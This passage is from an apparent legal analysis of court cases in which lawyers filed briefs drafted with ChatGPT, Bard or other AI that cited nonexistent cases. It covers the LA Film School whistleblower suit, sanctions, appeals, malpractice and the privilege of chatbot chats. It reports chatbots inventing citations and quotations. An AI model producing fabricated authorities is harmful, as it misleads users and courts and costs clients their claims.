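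People without lawyers could lose the most from a strict order. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University argued that a ban on AI deprives people who can't afford a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid of a valuable resource. His objection applies less to Judge Blumenfeld's order, which requires disclosure and checking but doesn't ban AI. Even so, someone without access to a legal database may struggle to verify a citation.

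Judges who issued these orders saw them mainly as a warning. Judge Kang wanted to educate lawyers who kept claiming not to know the risks. Gene Pratter, a judge in Pennsylvania, compared her AI order to one requiring people who represented themselves to disclose any behind-the-scenes help from a lawyer. She wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". In the film school case the roles were reversed, with a lawyer signing a brief written by a hidden author who had no legal training.

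Disclosure also helps a judge in ways that Rule 11 does not. With a declaration, the judge knows which filings to examine more closely before anyone relies on them. The lawyer also has to make a specific statement about checking the filing while errors can still be corrected. To make an honest declaration, Kleiman would have had to verify the brief or admit that he had not.

The three cases before Judge Blumenfeld suggest that his order works better for punishing bad filings than for preventing them. In each case, the lawyer failed to disclose the use of AI, and the judge found out only after noticing errors. Lawyers who are too careless to check a brief may also be too careless to follow a standing order. But this evidence is one-sided. A lawyer who reads the order, checks the citations and corrects a false one never receives an order to show cause, so nobody knows how many errors the order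 has prevented.

The declaration requirement may become less useful as AI becomes common in ordinary legal software. Section 5(c) covers AI that generates "any portion" of a filing, and Judge Blumenfeld faulted Khalifeh under it for using a tool only to find cases and organize arguments. On that reading, a lawyer who uses an AI search in a legal database may have to attach the same declaration as one who files a client's ChatGPT draft. If most filings include a declaration, declarations will no longer help the judge decide which filings to check.

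## Whether the brief cost the whistleblowers their case

TheWrap's article attributed the dismissal to the age of the alleged conduct, but its headline, which put the dismissal "after" the plaintiffs' use of ChatGPT, could easily suggest that the chatbot lost them the case. Both explanations could be partly true. Some of the claims were too old only if the three-year limit did not apply, and a brief with almost no law in it was poorly suited to arguing that it did.

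The invented case probably did not change the outcome, because without it the brief would still have contained little besides two irrelevant decisions. It is harder to say whether a lawyer who had read the complaint and researched the law could have saved part of the suit.

### How a weak brief can lose a motion

A judge who receives an unsupported argument does not have to look for the missing support. Under Section 6(d) of Judge Blumenfeld's standing order in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a legal argument without authority "may be deemed waived or forfeited", meaning the party can no longer rely on it. If the brief argued that the relators had extra time because the school had hidden the fraud, but cited neither the statute nor *Cochise*, the judge could have treated that argument as if nobody had made it. The Ninth Circuit likewise declined to consider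 arguments that a party had raised without developing them in *Independent Towers of Washington v. Washington* (2003).

A party that files nothing is in a worse position, because the standing order says the judge will probably grant a motion that nobody opposes on time. The order quotes Local Rule 7-12, under which a failure to file "may be deemed consent". Kleiman did file a brief, so this rule would have mattered only if the judge had struck it, and neither TheWrap nor MyNewsLA reported that he did. The judge also ruled about six months after the brief arrived, which is longer than he would need to grant a motion by default, though some of that time may have gone into finding out about ChatGPT.

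The best public evidence that the brief affected the outcome comes from *Judge Tosses Suit Against LA Film School*, which says the judge called the brief's arguments "untethered" to the governing law "in granting the school's motion to dismiss". This wording suggests that the remark was part of his reasons for ending the suit, not only part of his criticism of Kleiman. But the reporter may have meant only that the remark and the dismissal were in the same ruling.

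### What a competent opposition could have argued

A good lawyer would have begun with the burden of proof. The time limit is a defense, so the school had to prove that the suit was late. In *Supermail Cargo v. United States* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge can dismiss a complaint as late only if it is clear that the plaintiff could not prove any facts that would make it timely.

On the next argument, the three-year limit, the relators could have cited *Cochise* and the trial court decisions under which only the Justice Department's knowledge counts. They could have added that nobody can say what officials should have known in 2020 without seeing the government's files, which the two sides had not yet exchanged. They could also have quoted the judge's March remark about disclosure, which FOX 35 reported.

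Full Sail deserved a separate argument. In the joint report that Kleiman / Rajaram filed in September 2025, the school's lawyers described the Department of Education's investigation as "into LAFS", the Los Angeles school, which then settled. That investigation is weak evidence that officials knew, or should have known, what Full Sail, a university in Florida, was doing. But the relators also knew less about Full Sail than about the Los Angeles school.

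For the newer claims, the brief needed to cite the paragraphs of the complaint that described events after June 2018, such as the graduation bonuses, and explain how each event led to a false claim for federal money.

The brief should also have asked for permission to amend the complaint in case the motion succeeded. Judge Blumenfeld writes in his standing order that he generally allows an amendment "unless it is clear the complaint is not correctible", and he cites a 1960 Ninth Circuit decision calling for "extreme liberality". Such a request is more persuasive if it lists the facts the plaintiff would add. Here, those facts might have been the names of recruiters who received bonuses after June 2018, with dates and amounts, or the reports in which the school counted the 2019 jobs. A lawyer could not have supplied these facts if Phillips and Chaib did not have them.

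### Why the suit might have failed anyway

The whistleblowers had already lost once, in March, without any reported AI problem. That ruling is only moderate evidence that they would have lost again, because they could try to fix most of the faults the judge found. But it shows how much depended on the complaint. On a motion to dismiss, a brief can direct the judge to facts in the complaint and explain why they matter, but it cannot add new ones. The standing order gives a plaintiff seven days to file an amended complaint unless the judge sets another date. If he set no other date in March, the whistleblowers had a week to rewrite a 61-page complaint, and that may have hurt them more than anything in the April brief.

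The brief also could not change when the events happened. The school's lawyers had listed the time limit as their first issue seven months before Kleiman filed the ChatGPT draft, so they did not get the idea from his mistakes. But the public accounts of the March ruling, by FOX 35, Full Sail University and Paul Hastings, do not mention the time limit. The judge may not have needed to decide it while the complaint had so many other faults. Or the relators may have answered the point adequately the first time and badly the second, which would be strong evidence that the April brief hurt their case. Only the two rulings and the briefs behind them could settle this.

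The missing citation to *Cochise* may have done less damage than it seems. The six-year and three-year limits are in the same subsection of the statute, so a judge who reads one will see the other. California's professional rules also require lawyers to tell a court about controlling authority that directly contradicts their position if the other side has not cited it. The school's lawyers therefore could not have argued that six years was the only limit without disclosing *Cochise*. The judge was less likely to get from anyone else a careful explanation of how the three-year limit applied to the 2017 audit and the 2020 settlement.

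The brief's likely effect therefore depends on the age of each claim. No brief could have saved the claims from before June 2014, and those from after June 2018 needed more detail than the relators seem to have had. A better brief could have helped most with the claims in between, which were in time only under the three-year limit. Even if the judge had accepted that limit, the relators would still have had to overcome the releases they had signed and meet Rule 9(b)'s requirement for detail. The brief may have lost them a chance on those claims, though not a very good one.

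Lawyers in other cases have at least partly succeeded despite worse errors. Charlotin told AFP that some still win despite invented citations "because they were right on the merits", and The Straits Times reported that a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over AI errors but granted part of the lawyer's motion.

### Whether the judge ended the suit as a punishment

Judges can also dismiss a case because a party or its lawyer broke the court's rules. Under Judge Blumenfeld's standing order, the judge may dismiss a case if the plaintiff's lawyer disobeys an order without a satisfactory explanation. In New York, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ended a case expressly because of a lawyer's repeated misuse of AI, according to ABA Journal's *Frustrated judge tosses case with fake AI citations*.

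In the Ninth Circuit, a judge must weigh five factors before doing this: the public's interest in resolving cases quickly, the trial court's need to manage its caseload, the risk of prejudice to the defendants, the policy of deciding cases on their merits, and the availability of milder sanctions. The appeals court applied them in *Ghazali v. Moran* (1995) and upheld the dismissal of a suit by a man who represented himself and had not answered a motion to dismiss. The local rules in Nevada, where he had sued, treated his silence as consent.

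The first two factors favor dismissal in almost any case where a lawyer has wasted the court's time. In the film school case, the other factors favored the relators. Answering a bad brief cost the school money but did not make the suit harder to defend, and the claims concerned public funds. The judge also had a milder sanction available, and he used it when he fined Kleiman.

Neither TheWrap nor MyNewsLA reported that the judge mentioned *Ghazali*. He didn't need to if he found the claims too old or too vague, because the five factors apply only when a judge dismisses a case because a party broke the rules. In the *Flowz Digital* case, he likewise penalized the lawyer, who had to pay $3,500 in May 2025, according to an order in *Twist it Up v. Annie International*. The fine and the reported reason for dismissal make it unlikely that he ended the film school suit as a punishment.

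A judge who wants to protect the client can let the lawyer file a corrected brief. The Oregon Court of Appeals did so for Bill Ghiorso, whose brief contained at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations. Opposing lawyers had warned him about the citations, and he did nothing for seven months. Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI* reported that the court fined him $10,000 but allowed a replacement brief with no new arguments. Mealey's *Judge: Brief Correcting AI Errors May Not Contain New Arguments* (2025) reported that a federal judge in San Francisco let a party withdraw and refile a motion with AI errors, but barred new arguments and new authorities.

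The press reports do not mention Kleiman asking to file a corrected brief in the film school case, or the judge offering to allow one. Under the terms set in San Francisco, a corrected brief would have helped the relators little. Kleiman could have removed the invented case, but the relators' brief needed new authorities more than corrections.

### An appeal

The relators had 30 days to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The federal rules allow 30 days in most civil cases and 60 when the United States is a party. In *Eisenstein v. City of New York* (2009), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government is a party to a qui tam suit only if it intervenes, so a relator who had appealed after 54 days was too late. The government had not intervened in the film school case, whatever its notice meant.

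If the clerk entered judgment on the day of the ruling, the time to appeal ran out on Monday 23 November 2026. The relators could still ask the judge for an extension during the following 30 days if they showed good cause or excusable neglect. If the clerk never entered the judgment as a separate document, which the rules usually require, the deadline could be in April 2027. TheWrap and MyNewsLA covered the ruling within days, too early to report whether the relators appealed.

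The April brief could also hurt the relators on appeal. The Ninth Circuit would not defer to Judge Blumenfeld on whether the claims were too old, but appeals courts ordinarily refuse to hear issues that a party did not raise in the trial court. They make an exception for issues that the trial judge decided anyway. If Judge Blumenfeld analyzed the three-year limit on his own, the relators could challenge his analysis even though they had neglected the limit in their brief. If he wrote that they had forfeited the point, they would first have to persuade the appeals court to excuse the forfeiture.

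They would also need a lawyer. Kleiman would be an awkward choice because his clients might do better by arguing that his brief made a difference, which he would have an interest in denying.

Phillips and Chaib could instead ask Judge Blumenfeld to reopen the case because of Kleiman's conduct. Clients are normally bound by their lawyer's mistakes, as the Supreme Court held in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962). The Ninth Circuit makes an exception for gross negligence that amounts to abandoning the client. In *Lal v. California* (2010), it gave a plaintiff relief after her lawyer missed court dates, misled her about the case and lost it by default. Filing a brief without reading it might count as gross negligence, but Phillips wrote the brief and could hardly claim that Kleiman hid its contents from him. Reopening the case would also achieve nothing if the claims were too old to succeed regardless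 of the brief.

### A malpractice claim

The relators could also sue Kleiman. After the judge's findings, they would have little trouble showing that he had been careless. But the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that a client who sues a lawyer must also prove that the result would have been better without the lawyer's mistake.

For Phillips and Chaib, this would mean proving that a competent brief would have defeated the motion, or at least won them another chance to amend their complaint, and that they would then have won money from the schools. Kleiman, after accusing the schools of fraud for two years, would have good reason to repeat their defenses. A jury might finally hear the evidence about two-day jobs and recruiters' bonuses, but neither school would be a party to the trial.

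Proving the value of a lost settlement would also be difficult. In the joint report, both sides said they had not discussed settlement and thought it premature. The schools disclosed that they had no insurance for the claims, which matters because a malpractice plaintiff in California has to show that the original defendant could have paid. Given the film school's revenue, showing ability to pay is probably easier than proving the fraud.

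If Phillips sued Kleiman, Kleiman could point out that Phillips had used ChatGPT, and California courts can reduce a client's damages for the client's own negligence. Phillips could reply that people hire lawyers to check such things. Chaib would have a stronger claim than Phillips if he took no part in drafting the brief. Neither outlet reported that the two men blame Kleiman. They generally have a year from discovering the mistake to sue him, although time doesn't count toward that limit while he still represents them in the same matter.

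### Whether the government can still sue

A relator's defeat can bind the United States even if the government took no part in the case, as the Supreme Court wrote of False Claims Act suits in *Eisenstein*. Judges often avoid this result when the relator's own failings ended the case. In *United States ex rel. Williams v. Bell Helicopter Textron* (2005), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that a trial judge should not have barred the government from suing just because a relator's complaint lacked detail. If the film school complaint failed for vagueness, the same reasoning would protect the government's ability to sue. That reasoning would help less with claims that Judge Blumenfeld found too old, because he would have had to consider what the government knew, and when, to decide that they were.

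Even if he left the government free to sue, a new suit would not keep the relators' filing date of June 2024, as the statute would have allowed if the government had taken over their suit. A suit filed in early December 2026 could reach back ten years at most, to December 2016, and most of the listed payments to vendors came before then. The government also faces a three-year limit, which expires in May 2027 at the latest if counted from the relators' disclosure to the Justice Department.

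Another insider could also try to bring a suit. Under *Kellogg Brown & Root v. United States ex rel. Carter* (2015), a qui tam suit blocks later, similar suits only while it is pending. But the new relator would be suing on the government's behalf, so any judgment that bound the government would bind that person too. The news coverage could also trigger the public-disclosure bar.

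## Cases in which the client supplied the AI text

In most reported cases of AI errors, the person who used the chatbot also filed the result. Phillips used ChatGPT but needed a lawyer to file what it produced. Published counts do not show how rare it is for a client to supply the AI text. *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* (Langan, Foss and Wells, 2025), for example, divides at least 147 federal cases between lawyers and people representing themselves.

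The closest parallels are cases from New York and Oregon. The New York client suffered no loss from the false citations, but the Oregon client lost a $12 million claim.

### Michael Cohen and Google Bard

Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, pleaded guilty to tax evasion, campaign finance violations and lying to banks and Congress. In December 2018 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison and three years of supervised release, a period after prison under conditions set by the court. Cohen later asked three times, unsuccessfully, for the supervision to end early. On 29 November 2023 his lawyer, David Schwartz, filed a fourth motion.

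Schwartz cited three decisions that do not exist. He wrote that in each one a judge had ended supervision early and the federal appeals court in New York had upheld the ruling. Judge Jesse Furman explained in *United States v. Cohen* (2024) how the cases got into the motion. Schwartz had sent Cohen a draft, and Cohen showed it to another lawyer, Danya Perry, who suggested citing a few cases in which judges had granted such requests. Cohen passed on her suggestion, then emailed Schwartz three cases with summaries from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

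In a declaration quoted by Fortune (2023), Cohen said he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine" and had often used it successfully to find accurate information. He had lost his law license and had no access to a legal database, so he trusted Schwartz to check the cases.

Schwartz thought that Perry had found the cases, and he didn't look them up because of her reputation. He told the judge that he would have looked them up if he had known they came from Cohen. He also recalled Cohen saying that Perry would supply cases, which Cohen denied. Judge Furman thought the disagreement didn't matter, because Perry's comments on the draft had already given Schwartz an honest reason to believe that she had found them.

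The prosecutors answered the motion without noticing that the cases were false. Perry then joined Cohen's defense and told the court that she could not verify them.

Because Judge Furman had raised the possibility of sanctions himself, the law in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, required him to find bad faith, not just carelessness, before imposing them. He called the citations "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but he believed Schwartz's account. Perry argued that even a quick read should have made Schwartz suspicious. The judge replied that this showed extreme carelessness at most, and that the government's lawyers had presumably read the same citations without noticing anything wrong.

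The invented cases also supported an undisputed point, that judges sometimes end supervision early, for which Perry cited many real decisions. A chatbot can therefore invent cases even for a strong argument, and a lawyer who checks only the doubtful points will miss some invented cases.

The judge had not warned Cohen that he might face a sanction, but wrote that he would not have sanctioned him even with a warning. As a client, Cohen was entitled to rely on his lawyer. It would also have been "downright irrational" for him to supply cases he knew were fake, since Schwartz, the government or the court would probably have found out. The same reasoning favors Phillips, who stood to gain millions if the suit succeeded and had no reason to put a false case in his own brief.

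Schwartz's position was better than Kleiman's in most respects. He had written his own motion and added three citations to it, while Kleiman had not finished reading the brief he filed. Schwartz believed that a skilled lawyer had found the cases, and said he would have checked them if he had known something close to what Kleiman knew, which was that the text came from his clients and from AI. Kleiman paid $5,000, while Schwartz and Cohen paid nothing.

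Part of that difference may come from the courts rather than the lawyers. The published findings against Kleiman describe neglect, not an intention to deceive, and neglect alone would not have been enough in New York. But a judge there might have inferred bad faith from his decision to file, without reading it, a brief that he knew a chatbot had written.

The *Cohen* ruling also gives lawyers an incentive not to ask a client where a draft came from, since not knowing can be safer if a penalty depends on what the lawyer believed. Judge Blumenfeld's standing order weakens that incentive by requiring lawyers before him to disclose AI text even if the client generated it.

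Judge Furman denied Cohen's motion because of testimony Cohen gave in October 2023 in New York State's case against Trump. Cohen testified that he had not evaded taxes and had lied to a judge when he pleaded guilty to evading them. Furman concluded that Cohen had lied under oath either in that testimony or in his guilty plea, and that neither possibility was a reason for leniency. He added in a footnote that he had not relied "in any way" on the nonexistent cases from Bard when he denied the motion. The press quoted no similar statement from Judge Blumenfeld, so it is unclear from the coverage whether the ChatGPT brief hurt the film school relators.

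### The Oregon winery case

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the client paid no money but lost her whole case. Joanne Couvrette had sued two of her brothers over Valley View Winery, which their parents started in southern Oregon in 1972, according to LexBlog. She claimed the brothers had conned their mother into giving up the business, and she sought $12 million, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reported. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, practiced in San Diego and had no Oregon license, so the local rules required an Oregon lawyer, Tim Murphy, to "meaningfully participate".

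Couvrette's side cited nonexistent cases in three briefs on whether either side should win without a trial, according to *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties* (Thiele, 2026). The first brief, filed on 31 January 2025, cited two. The brothers' lawyers pointed these out on 4 April, and on the same day Couvrette's side filed a second brief citing seven more. Three weeks later it filed a notice correcting the first two. Its third brief, filed on 2 May, contained another six nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

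When the brothers' lawyers told Brigandi they would seek sanctions, he said he would respond with another notice of corrections. That notice removed some quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. Judge Mark Clarke wrote that Brigandi had "attempted a cover-up".

The evidence that Couvrette drafted the briefs is largely her silence. The defense described her as "a serial self-represented litigator" who had probably used the AI, and neither she nor Brigandi offered evidence to the contrary. Judge Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes". He also had no evidence that she had reason to think Brigandi was checking her drafts. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, says more cautiously that a client "may have played a role" with an unidentified AI tool.

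The judge's inference was reasonable, since Couvrette could easily have denied writing the briefs, but it was weaker evidence than Phillips's admission. No outlet reported a penalty for Phillips.

Judge Clarke fined Brigandi $500 for each of the 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of the eight fabricated quotations, a total of $15,500. In March 2026 he also awarded the brothers $94,704.38 in legal fees and costs. Brigandi owed 85 percent of that, about $80,500, and Murphy the remaining $14,200. Murphy told a reporter that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs. In saying this he came close to admitting the violation, because the local rules required him to take part.

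At the Oregon rate, the one nonexistent case in the film school brief would have cost Kleiman $500. That rate penalizes false citations but not filing a brief without reading it, so Judge Blumenfeld's $5,000 penalty is probably a better measure of what Kleiman did.

The dismissal punished the conduct of Couvrette's side and did not depend on whether her brothers had done anything wrong. Judge Clarke struck the three briefs, refused to let her side file new ones and dismissed her claims with prejudice. He called this "terminating sanctions", which are sanctions that end a case because of misconduct. He cited her side's earlier violations of the local rules as an alternative ground. In 2024 the plaintiffs started two small claims actions against the same people over the same property without Murphy's knowledge, and they filed a motion that broke the rules. The court warned them then that another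 violation might end the case.

Rule 11 does not allow such fines against clients who have lawyers, so the lawyers had to pay all the money. But the rule does not bar dismissal, so Couvrette risked losing her claim, which was a much greater loss. Even if the $12 million claim had only a 1 percent chance of success, its expected value was $120,000, more than the two lawyers owed together.

Oregon and Los Angeles are both in the Ninth Circuit, so the same five factors govern dismissals for misconduct in each. The facts were much worse in Oregon. Couvrette's side filed two more bad briefs after the first and tried to hide the problem, while the reports on the film school case describe one brief with one nonexistent case, and no cover-up. Judge Clarke blamed the client as well as the lawyer, unlike the New York judge who ended the *Flycatcher* case.

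Candor might have saved Couvrette's claims. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, another Oregon federal case from 2025, a law firm mistakenly filed two fake citations generated by AI. The firm promptly admitted the error and took steps to correct it, and the judge imposed no sanction, according to NWSidebar.

The comparison between Brigandi and Kleiman is less clear, because neither Thiele nor ABA Journal reported whether Brigandi had read the briefs or knew that AI had produced them. Judge Clarke found no evidence that he had taken any steps to verify the legal arguments. Couvrette said she planned to appeal.

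### Whether a client's chats stay private

If Phillips had told ChatGPT what he remembered or asked it about the weak points in his case, those chats could have been more useful to the film school than his brief. Two federal rulings from February 2026 conflict on whether an opposing party can obtain such chats.

The better-known ruling came in the criminal case of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to write reports on his possible defenses, and later gave the reports to his lawyers. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that the documents were confidential, and prosecutors asked for permission to read them.

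Judge Jed Rakoff's memorandum in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) rejects both protections the defense claimed. The first was attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The judge held that Claude is not a lawyer and that this alone defeated the claim. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

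He found the purpose of the chats a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but conceded that they had not told him to do so. If they had, the judge wrote, Claude might have resembled an expert who works as a lawyer's agent, whose exchanges with a client can be privileged. Without such an instruction, it did not help that Heppner later gave the reports to his lawyers, because giving a lawyer a document does not make it privileged. Heppner had also typed in some information from his lawyers, and the judge held that he gave up any privilege in it by sharing it with Anthropic.

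The second protection was the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit. Judge Rakoff read it as mainly protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time, so the doctrine did not cover them. The judge declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), another decision in his district, which had protected material that a client prepared without a lawyer's direction.

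In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled the other way. He refused to make the plaintiff, who was representing herself in an employment suit, hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. He reasoned that using a chatbot does not reveal anything to an opponent, because a chatbot is a tool and not a person. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* dates that ruling the same day as *Warner*, while NDNY-FCBA, the website of a federal bar association in New York State, puts *Heppner* a week later. Both are right, because Judge Rakoff announced his decision on 10 February and explained it in writing on 17 February.

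The two judges disagreed mainly about whether typing into a chatbot counts as telling someone. Clients often write notes for their lawyers in online word processors, and few people would say that this shares the notes with the software company. Judge Rakoff answered that documents in such software are not automatically privileged either, and that Heppner had shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude before his lawyers saw them. His reliance on the privacy policy is less convincing, since many email and storage companies also reserve the right to disclose customers' data in some circumstances. The fact that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude is a stronger ground.

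Some lawyers read *Heppner* too broadly. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that using AI in a legal matter does not automatically destroy privilege, and notes that the judge applied ordinary principles. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* compares Heppner's chats to a Google search, which would not have been privileged either, and highlights the judge's comments on AI use directed by a lawyer.

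Neither ruling binds a court in Los Angeles. Phillips had a lawyer, as Heppner did, but he was more like Warner because he was a civil plaintiff doing a lawyer's work himself. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) would also have helped him, since it protects material prepared for a lawsuit "by or for another party or its representative", and Phillips was a party. In *United States v. Sanmina* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that disclosing such material to an outsider ends the protection only if the outsider is an adversary or the disclosure makes it much easier for an adversary to get it. OpenAI was not allied with the film school. Phillips would therefore have had a good argument under the work product doctrine but a poor one under attorney-client privilege.

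The work-product argument is the stronger one, but an opponent can sometimes obtain work product by showing a substantial need for it. Neither work-product protection nor attorney-client privilege covers the underlying facts. If Phillips knew when the paid placements had stopped, the school's lawyers could have asked him about that under oath, even if he had also told ChatGPT.

Whistleblowers risk more than most litigants when they carelessly paste case material into a chatbot. Their complaints start out under seal, and a judge who considers the chatbot's owner an outsider might treat pasting in the complaint as a breach of that seal. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. United States ex rel. Rigsby* (2016) that such a breach does not require dismissal, but it left judges free to impose other penalties. That risk had passed by April 2026 in the film school case, because the complaint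 had been public for months. A whistleblower's evidence may also include an employer's confidential records or students' personal details. Courts give whistleblowers some leeway to share such records with the government and their own lawyers, but that does little to justify giving them to a software company.

The safest course for a relator is to ask the lawyer before using AI. If the lawyer directs the work in writing and chooses a service that promises to keep the data confidential, the relator can answer Judge Rakoff's main objections. Kleiman knew that his clients had used AI, but he had not directed them to. If he had told Phillips to use ChatGPT, the chats would have been easier to protect, and he would have been more clearly responsible for checking the result.

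Heppner's lawyers received their client's AI text as information for themselves and, unlike Kleiman, did not file it as a brief. No one was fined, and nobody accused the lawyers of citing a false case. But Heppner was harmed, because prosecutors could read what he had written about his defense.

### The case for and against client drafting

People who draft their own legal papers often do so because they can't afford a lawyer. Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, describes self-representation as an economic choice for millions of Americans and notes that AI tools now draft complaints and explain statutes for them. Mohamed and Curran (2026), lawyers who advise businesses on such claims, acknowledge in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* that the tools can help people with legitimate claims organize facts and understand the process.

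The argument about cost is weaker for a relator, who must have a lawyer anyway. Whistleblower lawyers usually work for a share of the recovery, so a client who writes the brief saves the lawyer's time more than the client's money. The client can still benefit if the lawyer spends the saved time on the law, or takes a case that would otherwise be too much work.

A better reason for letting clients draft is that they know the facts. Phillips could have told Kleiman which vendors the school was still paying after June 2018, or which paragraph of the complaint described a particular payment. Citing the complaint was the one part of the work that Phillips was better qualified to do than his lawyer, but the brief barely cited it, so the relators got little of the benefit of client drafting while taking on most of the risk.

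A client's AI draft also saves a lawyer less work than it seems to. A chatbot produces pages of argument in minutes, but the lawyer still has to research the law to judge whether they are right. When the draft contains little law, as Phillips's did, the lawyer must do nearly all the research that writing the brief would have required. A client's account of the facts takes much less work to use, since the lawyer can check it against the documents.

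Bad drafts also cost the other side money. Mohamed and Curran warn that polished AI filings raise defense costs even when the claims have little support. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, lawyers who represent employers say that people without lawyers use AI to file in large volumes, which lengthens cases and raises settlement values. Both groups have paying defense clients, so they have an interest in saying this. The Oregon fee award, which covered only the costs that resulted directly from the misuse of AI, is firmer evidence. It was about six times the fine.

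Opponents cannot ignore doubtful citations either. In the Minnesota case *Nuvola v. Wright*, a judge criticized a lawyer who had not looked up his opponent's cases and so did not notice that some did not exist. Thiele reports that the judge wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense".

The strongest objection to client drafting is that everyone involved may expect someone else to check the law. Cohen relied on Schwartz to check the cases, and Schwartz relied on Perry, who had never seen them. Courts deal with this by holding the lawyer responsible. Castel (2023) wrote in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, the ruling on the first widely known ChatGPT brief, that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role".

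Making a lawyer responsible for a brief does not ensure that any lawyer reads it in full. Kleiman was accountable for every word of the April brief, but no lawyer had fully read it when the relators went into the motion.

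## Two cases with opposite results for the client

Two federal rulings from early 2026 had very different results for clients whose lawyers had filed false citations. In New York, a company called Affable Avenue lost its case because its lawyer kept filing them. In Louisiana, Herbert Brooks won part of a motion although his lawyer's brief contained seven false quotations. Both lawyers had used AI themselves, and neither judge blamed the client for the errors.

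### Three false filings in New York

Two companies named Flycatcher sued Affable and other sellers in December 2024 for trademark infringement, unfair competition and encouraging the sale of stolen goods. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla described at length how Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, responded.

On 20 June 2025 Feldman filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against Affable. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, Top Experience, emailed Feldman two days later. MacMull had found at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations Feldman attributed to them. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief by the next afternoon. Feldman blamed the cost of legal databases and asked MacMull to check a new draft. He also falsely said he had already told the court about the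 problem.

MacMull reported the errors on 26 June. Judge Failla wrote that she was "dismayed" and ordered Feldman to explain why she should not strike the brief and sanction him. He replied a day late, in a letter that compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and quoted *Fahrenheit 451*. The letter also attributed a sentence to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ChatGPT case, but Failla found that it came from an article on a law firm's website.

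On 18 July she refused to let him replace the brief. He had promised to adopt "database reconciliation procedures", which she said most lawyers call "conducting legal research". She told him that using new technology did not excuse him from checking his cases.

Three weeks later, while waiting for a hearing on his conduct, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The judge found no such case at the volume and page he gave, only part of a criminal appeal. He meant a different *Himmelstein* decision, on New York consumer law, which Flycatcher had cited correctly, as had Feldman himself in an earlier letter. He was describing his opponent's argument, so the false citation could not have helped his client, Affable. After he tried to defend the citation, the judge warned that she might enter a default judgment against Affable.

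At the hearing on 22 August, Feldman admitted under oath that he had used AI to some extent, but he often did not answer the question. He said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, which might have introduced the errors, and conceded that he had not fully checked it himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, at a bar association library, but said he had run out of time. When the judge remarked that a quarter of the cases he cited did not exist, he corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60.

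Because Judge Failla had raised the sanctions herself, she could impose them only if she found bad faith, the same requirement that applied in Michael Cohen's case. She relied partly on "conscious avoidance", which means knowing that something is very likely true and deliberately not confirming it. She found that when Feldman wrote the first brief, before anyone had warned him, he knew AI might produce false citations. She also found that she had warned him of this herself before he filed the other two. Feldman could not claim, as Cohen's lawyer had, that he trusted another lawyer's research.

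### Why the client lost

In a default judgment, the plaintiff wins without the court deciding whether the accusations are true. Courts usually enter one against a defendant who never responds to a suit. Affable had responded, but on 5 February 2026 the judge struck its motion and entered default judgment against it. She put off deciding damages until she had dealt with the other defendants. Affable lost its chance to argue that the complaint was inadequate or that the dispute belonged in arbitration. Top Experience had filed its own motion the same day as Affable, and the judge decided it separately.

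Federal judges in New York weigh five factors before ending a case as a punishment: bad faith, harm to the other side, a pattern of misconduct, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Judge Failla found that all five favored default and gave particular weight to the pattern. She also had to consider milder sanctions, but she thought they would fail because her orders and threats had not stopped Feldman, he had not used the means he had to check his cases, and he offered no convincing plan to change.

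That reasoning is persuasive about Feldman but less so about Affable. The judge had not yet fined Feldman, and she did not discuss removing him from the case or giving Affable time to hire another lawyer. A new lawyer would probably have ended the false filings. Striking only the motion would have removed Affable's request for dismissal but left it able to contest the accusations.

None of the five factors concerns what the client knew or did. The judge did not find that Affable knew about the false citations, or say whether anyone at the company had seen her warnings. Court orders normally reach a client through its lawyer, and Feldman had good reason not to pass these on.

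She cited *Link v. Wabash Railroad* to answer the objection about punishing a client. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an injury suit in that case after the plaintiff's lawyer missed a conference. The majority reasoned that the plaintiff had chosen his lawyer freely and that sparing him would make the defendant suffer for the lawyer's failures instead. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the man had only trusted his lawyer, as clients generally do.

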